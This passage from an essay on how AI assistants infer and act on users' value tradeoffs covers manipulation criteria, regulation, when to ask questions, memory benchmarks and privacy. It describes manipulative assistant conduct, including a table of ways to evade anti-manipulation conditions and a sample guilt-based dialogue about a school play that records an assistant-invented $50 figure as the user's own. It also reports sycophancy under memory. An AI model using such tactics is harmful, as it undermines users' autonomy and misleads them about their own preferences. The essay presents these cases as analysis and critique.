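With equal weights, A comes to 51 and B is clearly better. A wins only if the present self gets less than about 8% of the weight. (The calculation leaves out past selves and assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable, which is debatable.)

This approach works when life causes the change, but an assistant could exploit it. If it could turn a user who takes A into someone who values an hour at only $3, that later self would score A at 90. With equal weights, A would then score about 65 overall and beat B, because the assistant had created a self that favors A. Anyone who uses Pettigrew's method to judge an assistant's influence therefore needs a separate reason to discount selves that the assistant created through manipulation.

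### The five conditions in *Constructive Alignment*

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions that an assistant's influence on preferences should meet.

| Condition | What it requires | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The assistant doesn't cause too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Talk a user out of keeping the Sabbath, so that it no longer conflicts with weekend pay |
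| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret the outcome, judged by their final preferences | Change the preferences that do the judging |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline | Make small changes by unfair means |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow on average | Use guilt without stating anything false |
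| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the assistant is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Sound certain |

Bounded influence is the condition aimed most directly at manipulation. It measures the gap between a person's expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline:

gap at time t = distance(average θ with the assistant, average θ under the baseline)

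Here θ stands for the person's preferences, and the average covers all possible outcomes. The sum of the gaps must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum.

Averaging can hide large effects. Suppose the user would value an hour at $20 under the baseline, and the assistant is equally likely to move that value to $10 or $30. The average is still $20, so the measured influence is zero. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline. With a maximum of $5, the formula allows a sudden jump of $5, but a gradual rise of $1 a year exceeds the maximum in the sixth year.

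More importantly, the conditions mostly concern the values a person ends up with, while the definitions of manipulation mostly concern the method of influence. Suppose the school play raises the value the user places on a free hour from $24 to $28. The change is small, the user believes nothing false, they feel less torn than before, they endorse the result, and they could still change their mind. The influence could therefore meet all five conditions, even though it moves the user past the break-even rate of $26 and decides which job they take. An open argument that moved them from $20 to $40 could fail because the change was too large. The conditions would work better alongside a rule about methods.

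Kanwal and Tran call the five conditions one possible set and acknowledge that somebody must choose the baseline and the limits. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing the student's development with what it would have been with a human tutor. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

One objection to those choices is that governing how people form preferences is paternalistic, because a company would decide how much a user's values may change, which of their beliefs are errors, and which inner conflicts need attention. The natural reply is that the rules restrict the assistant, while the user remains free to change their mind because of friends, books or experiences at work. A rule against exploiting guilt is no more paternalistic than a rule against lying to customers.

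That reply works for limits on methods, but it is weaker for limits on the amount of change. A user who asks for help caring less about money could reach the limit, and the assistant would then refuse to continue. An exception for consent is sensible, and Sunstein concludes that a person's consent can justify even manipulation. The reply fails when an assistant steers people away from preferences that its developer considers distorted, as Kanwal and Tran would sometimes allow. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating someone towards a goal they already have still imposes an end on them, because it denies them the choice of whether and how to pursue it. Steering them towards a goal they don't have is even harder to defend.

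### Company rules and the law

Companies and lawmakers have to write rules about manipulation before philosophers agree on how to define it. In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026), Sunstein warns that algorithms and AI make it possible to manipulate people into giving up their time and money. He has proposed a legal right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that.

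OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec makes human agency one of its five core values. Its warning against privately deciding what someone "really" wants addresses the kind of paternalism that worries critics of Kanwal and Tran. An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific about methods. It prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. That wording covers a one-sided summary if the model is steering the user toward offer B. It fits less well if the model has no agenda and has only learned that users enjoy hearing their own views repeated.

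Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, combines several of the philosophical definitions. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also forbids creating false impressions through selective framing of true statements. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Mentioning the school play is an accurate appeal with some relevance to a choice about working hours, so the rule on emotion doesn't clearly exclude it. The disclosure test works better here, since few users would be happy to hear that the assistant mentioned the play because it expected this to upset them.

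Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

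The ban covers effects as well as intent, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's decisions. But the requirement of significant harm excludes most of what an assistant could do to a user comparing two decent jobs. Article 5 could apply if an assistant used guilt to push an indebted parent into a ruinous loan. It probably wouldn't apply if the same guilt led the parent to take offer B and give up $15,000 a year for 576 free hours, even if they would otherwise have chosen the money.

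## When to infer, when to ask, and how to leave the user in control

According to decision theory, an assistant should ask about a tradeoff rather than guess when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the burden of the question. Rules against manipulation limit how the assistant may influence the user, but they don't settle when it should ask.

### What a question about the job offers is worth

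After the user refused overtime, the assistant estimated an 80% chance that they valued a free hour at $40 and a 20% chance that they valued it at $15. Offer B gives them 576 more free hours a year than offer A and pays $15,000 less.

| | Free hour worth $40 | Free hour worth $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Value of the 576 hours | $23,040 | $8,640 |
| Yearly gain from choosing B over A | $8,040 | −$6,360 |

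On average, B is better by $5,160 a year, so an assistant that can't ask should recommend B. That recommendation has a 20% chance of costing the user $6,360 a year:

expected loss = 0.2 × $6,360 = $1,272

A question that always revealed the true value of an hour would remove this loss, so it is worth up to $1,272. If the user's time is worth $40 an hour, a two-minute answer costs them about $1.33.

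Real answers are less reliable. In the logistic model used earlier for the job offers, a user who values an hour at $15 still picks B 13% of the time, and one who values it at $40 picks A 8% of the time. The question helps when an answer of A corrects a wrong guess, and hurts when an answer of A overturns a right one:

0.2 × 0.871 × $6,360 − 0.8 × 0.082 × $8,040 ≈ $580

| Question | Chance of answering B if an hour is worth $15 | Chance of answering B if an hour is worth $40 | Worth of the question |
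|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly informative question | 0% | 100% | $1,272 |
| "Would you take A or B?" | 13% | 92% | About $580 |
| "Wouldn't a devoted parent want B?" | 70% | 98% | About $250 |

The assistant learns less from the leading question because most people agree with it regardless of how much they value an hour. An answer of B should raise the assistant's confidence only from 80% to 85%, but an assistant that doesn't realize the question is leading will raise it to 97%. The figures for the leading question are invented, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a leading question changes how much the user values an hour.

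An assistant doesn't need to ask about trivial choices. Suppose it is 80% sure that the user would end an email with "Best wishes" rather than "Kind regards", and a wrong guess would cause 20 cents' worth of annoyance. Asking would save the user at most 4 cents' worth of annoyance on average, but the ten seconds spent answering costs 11 cents' worth of their time.

The rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities. In the feedback-loop example, the assistant reached 99.6% confidence when only about 90% was justified. A perfect question is worth $636 at 90% confidence but only $25 at 99.6%, so overconfidence makes an assistant less likely to ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

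An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time can also fail to ask questions that are valuable together. At 90% confidence, B remains the better recommendation whichever offer the user picks, so asking them to choose once is worth nothing. But two equally reliable questions with independent errors are worth about $430 together, because the recommendation would change if the user picked A both times.

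### Tests of the rule

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that decide when to ask a question and when to act. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be after hearing the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question's net value is positive. In one task, the agent saw a person's past choices between flights and could ask about their preferences before predicting the next choice. Other tasks included medical diagnosis and online shopping.

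The rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse in a guessing game when each question carried a large penalty, scoring −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The agent also looks only one question ahead, so it could stop too early when two questions are useful only together.

REVOIR, a method from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), also takes into account that users can correct the assistant afterwards. In a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct an answer, asking first often had no benefit.

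That is a good reason to draft an email without asking about its tone, but a poor reason to guess about a new job, because the user may resign from their old one before noticing the mistake. REVOIR's users were also simulated, and real people are less reliable at correcting an AI. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people work with an AI planner that lacked some facts. After a faulty plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies.

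Tang and colleagues also tested whether models ask about the facts that matter to a decision. Four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, but also 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. This suggests that models are poor at judging which answers would affect a decision. The facts were practical ones, such as when a driver had to return, so the result may not carry over to values.

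The burden of a question on the user is the hardest part of the rule to estimate. Dong's team gave every question the same penalty, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. The burden also depends on when the assistant asks. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions that shape chatbots' behaviour, users would rather adjust that behaviour in a dedicated settings area than be interrupted in the middle of a task. An assistant could leave questions about tone to a settings page and interrupt only for decisions like the job offers, where the tradeoff is part of the task.

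### A procedure for the job offers

When a question is worth asking, the assistant can combine inference with asking. The procedure below is a proposal, and researchers have tested some of its steps much more than others. One step is to tell the user what the assistant's guess is based on. Participants in the interview study *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted this kind of explanation. One said the assistant should know why it had used a memory.

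| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Infer a tentative weight | Tests show that models find many preferences in past chats but often miss incidental ones |
| State the guess and what it rests on | Interviews show that some users want this, but not that it makes the guess more accurate |
| Ask in two formats | Experiments show that formats can disagree, which makes a second one a useful check |
| Show what each answer implies and let the user revise | Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended a similar approach in 1993, as a proposal for surveys |
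| Record the answer with its date and context | EvoMem's history of updates raised accuracy by an average of 1.5% in tests of AI agents |
| Check again after major changes | In HorizonBench, two recent models did better when they saw the user state the new preference |

In the example, a second question as reliable as the first would raise the value of asking from about $580 to $920 if the errors in the two answers were independent. Errors within the same conversation rarely are, so the real gain is smaller.

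The assistant might say, "In March you turned down overtime at $30 an hour. That could mean you'd rather have time than money, but I don't know why you said no." If the user explains that they were avoiding their manager, the refusal is no longer evidence about free time, so the assistant goes back to 50% for each value. A perfect question is then worth $3,180.

The assistant asks which offer the user would take, and they pick B. It then asks what salary would make B exactly as good as A, and they answer $80,000. "Those answers imply different choices," the assistant replies. "Taking B at $75,000 means a free hour is worth at least $26 to you. Needing $80,000 means it's worth about $17, which would make A the better offer. Does either sound right?" The user realizes that $80,000 was what they thought the job should pay. They would take B for as little as $70,000, which means a free hour is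 worth about $35 to them.

The assistant recommends B and offers to save a note: "In October, the user said they would accept B for as little as $70,000, after first saying $80,000. At $70,000, they would give up about $35 for each hour cut by going from 50 hours a week to 38. Their refusal to work overtime in March was about a manager." If the user later has a child or takes on a large debt, the assistant can ask whether the note still applies.

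A manipulative assistant could reach the same recommendation much faster. It might say, "You've always put your family first, and I remember how awful you felt about missing the school play. For a parent like you, an hour at home must be worth at least $50. So it's B, isn't it?" The user says they suppose so, and the assistant saves "values free time at $50 an hour".

Both users end up with B. But in the honest conversation, the assistant would have recommended A if the user had stood by $80,000. In the manipulative version, choosing A would mean denying that they put their family first. The saved note also omits that the $50 came from the assistant, so the assistant could treat it as the user's own figure in a later conversation.

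### Can stating the guess anchor the user?

Telling users what an assistant has inferred could influence their answers. In experiments, starting numbers influenced answers more when they seemed relevant, and a figure based on the user's own history seems very relevant. That is why the assistant in the honest conversation mentions the refusal but not its estimate of $40 an hour. But mentioning the refusal also suggests an answer, and a user might choose B just to be consistent with it.

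The assistant could ask its questions first and reveal its guess afterwards. This keeps the guess from influencing the answers, but the user has to answer without knowing what the assistant has already inferred about them. When the decision is close, asking first is probably better, because even a small influence could change the result. A developer could test whether seeing the guess changes users' answers by showing it to half of them before the questions and to the other half afterwards, then comparing the two groups' answers.

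### When to leave a stored preference out

An accurate note about free time is relevant to the choice between A and B, but not to a question about how a pension works. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test of whether models can distinguish relevant notes from irrelevant ones. In one example, an assistant has a record that a user likes music with a strong rhythm, and the user asks for something to help them sleep.

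Depending on the request, an assistant should ignore the user's preference, combine it with general suggestions, or build the whole answer around it. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when they had one preference to consider.

| | Ignore it | Combine it with general suggestions | Build the answer around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
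| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models did worst when they should have ignored the preference, even though their instructions told them to judge whether it applied. With several preferences to consider, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results are mixed, since the smallest model did worst. All four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

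Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers each way of using the preference and has a model predict how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted that. Someone who wanted rhythmic music, for example, would probably have asked for it. RP-Reasoner compares the predicted wording with the actual request and also considers how plausible each use is for this user. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, it raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 83%. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied lowered the share to 24%.

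*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test items covering 20 users to measure three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant memories, agreeing too readily, and giving similar answers to different questions. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and simple retrieval of past text generally lowered them less than more elaborate memory systems did.

Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up irrelevant memories. The results on agreement are more informative. In moral and social disputes, GPT-4o mini's score for not automatically taking the user's side fell from 83 out of 100 without memory to between 43 and 51 with memory.

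Hu and colleagues also tried five remedies, such as making the model check each memory's relevance or condensing the memories first. The methods with the largest gains (up to 20%) often made models worse, by up to 8.5%, at using memory when they should. Methods without this side effect improved scores by at most 6.7%. The test uses synthetic, single-turn questions, so it can't measure how people react when an assistant keeps returning to the same facts about them.

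Google has reported similar problems in a real product. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes Gemini's "tunnel vision", such as planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. Gemini might also suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak.

When an assistant is unsure of a note about a user's value tradeoffs, it can reduce the harm from a mistake by using the note to decide what to ask rather than what to recommend. If the note about free time is wrong, a question about working hours wastes a minute, while a recommendation based on the note could cost the user $6,360 a year.

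### What users can see and change

Gemini now lets users inspect and correct what it remembers, as ChatGPT and Claude already did. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the feature is officially available to adults in the US with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the US. The other details in the table come from the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

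| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and correct memory | Editable summary, which may leave out details | List of topics that users can edit one by one | Editable summary, rolling out since November 2026 |
| Get an answer without memory | Start an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat | Pause memory | Turn personalization off for one chat, or select "Try without personalization" |
| Remove a fact | Delete the memory and the chats and files that contain it, and disconnect any app that does | Delete the topic, because deleting the chat leaves it in place | Delete the chats that contain it and disconnect any app that does |

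ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. When a note records a value tradeoff, though, the user needs to know whether it still affects the advice, and they can't tell from whether ChatGPT mentions it. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Gemini's "Try without personalization" option is a more direct check. If Gemini recommends B with memory and A without it, something in memory may have changed the recommendation, and the user can look for it. Answers also vary by chance, so it helps to repeat the comparison a few times.

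Deleting an inferred value is harder than deleting an address. An assistant may have inferred that someone cares about free time from dozens of chats about cancelled dinners and late trains. If the user deletes the inference but keeps the chats, the assistant may make the same inference again. Some systems also don't reliably erase or edit information when asked. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems with 100 requests to erase information and 164 to edit it, and concluded that developers need to make both erasing and editing more dependable.

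Studies of editable preferences have a narrower focus. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with a system called Malleable Prompting by having 12 people who used AI tools every day try both. The study looked at whether the system helped them control the generated text and see the effects of changing a preference. A similar trial for value tradeoffs would have to follow people for months and check whether their corrected profiles predicted choices they later endorsed.

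Even a good profile editor doesn't help if people approve their profiles without reading them. If 30% of users read a profile before approving it, and those who do catch a wrong note 90% of the time, a wrong note survives with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%. If users always approve correct notes, approval raises the assistant's confidence that a note is correct from 80% to only about 85%.

Telling the user about one inferred preference when it matters should work better than presenting a long profile in advance. For example, the assistant could say, "I'm about to recommend B because you seem to prefer time to money. Is that right?" This is short and makes the consequence clear. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from hiding memory controls deep in a settings menu, so that users can find and correct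 wrong inferences.

### Keeping inferred values private

An inferred value can reveal more than the user meant to share. Placing a low value on free time may suggest debt, and refusing to work on Saturdays may suggest religion. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memories that ChatGPT users donated to researchers, notes repeated concerns about sensitive and inferred attributes.

AI companies place some limits on what their assistants remember or assume about sensitive topics. Claude doesn't save these topics by default, and if a user allows it to, it displays a notice each time it saves one. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Google aims for Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about such data. But rules based on topics can miss a note such as "never works Saturdays", which could hint at the user's religion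 without mentioning it.

Knowing the reason behind a user's choice helps the assistant interpret a note about it correctly, but the reason may also be the most private part of the note. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and letting users decline questions. An assistant can do the same when storing notes by asking the user whether to save the reason, only the conclusion, or neither.

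A user often has to choose between two options only once, so the assistant can use their answers in that conversation without saving them. ChatGPT users can already get this with a temporary chat, which can draw on existing memories but doesn't add new ones.
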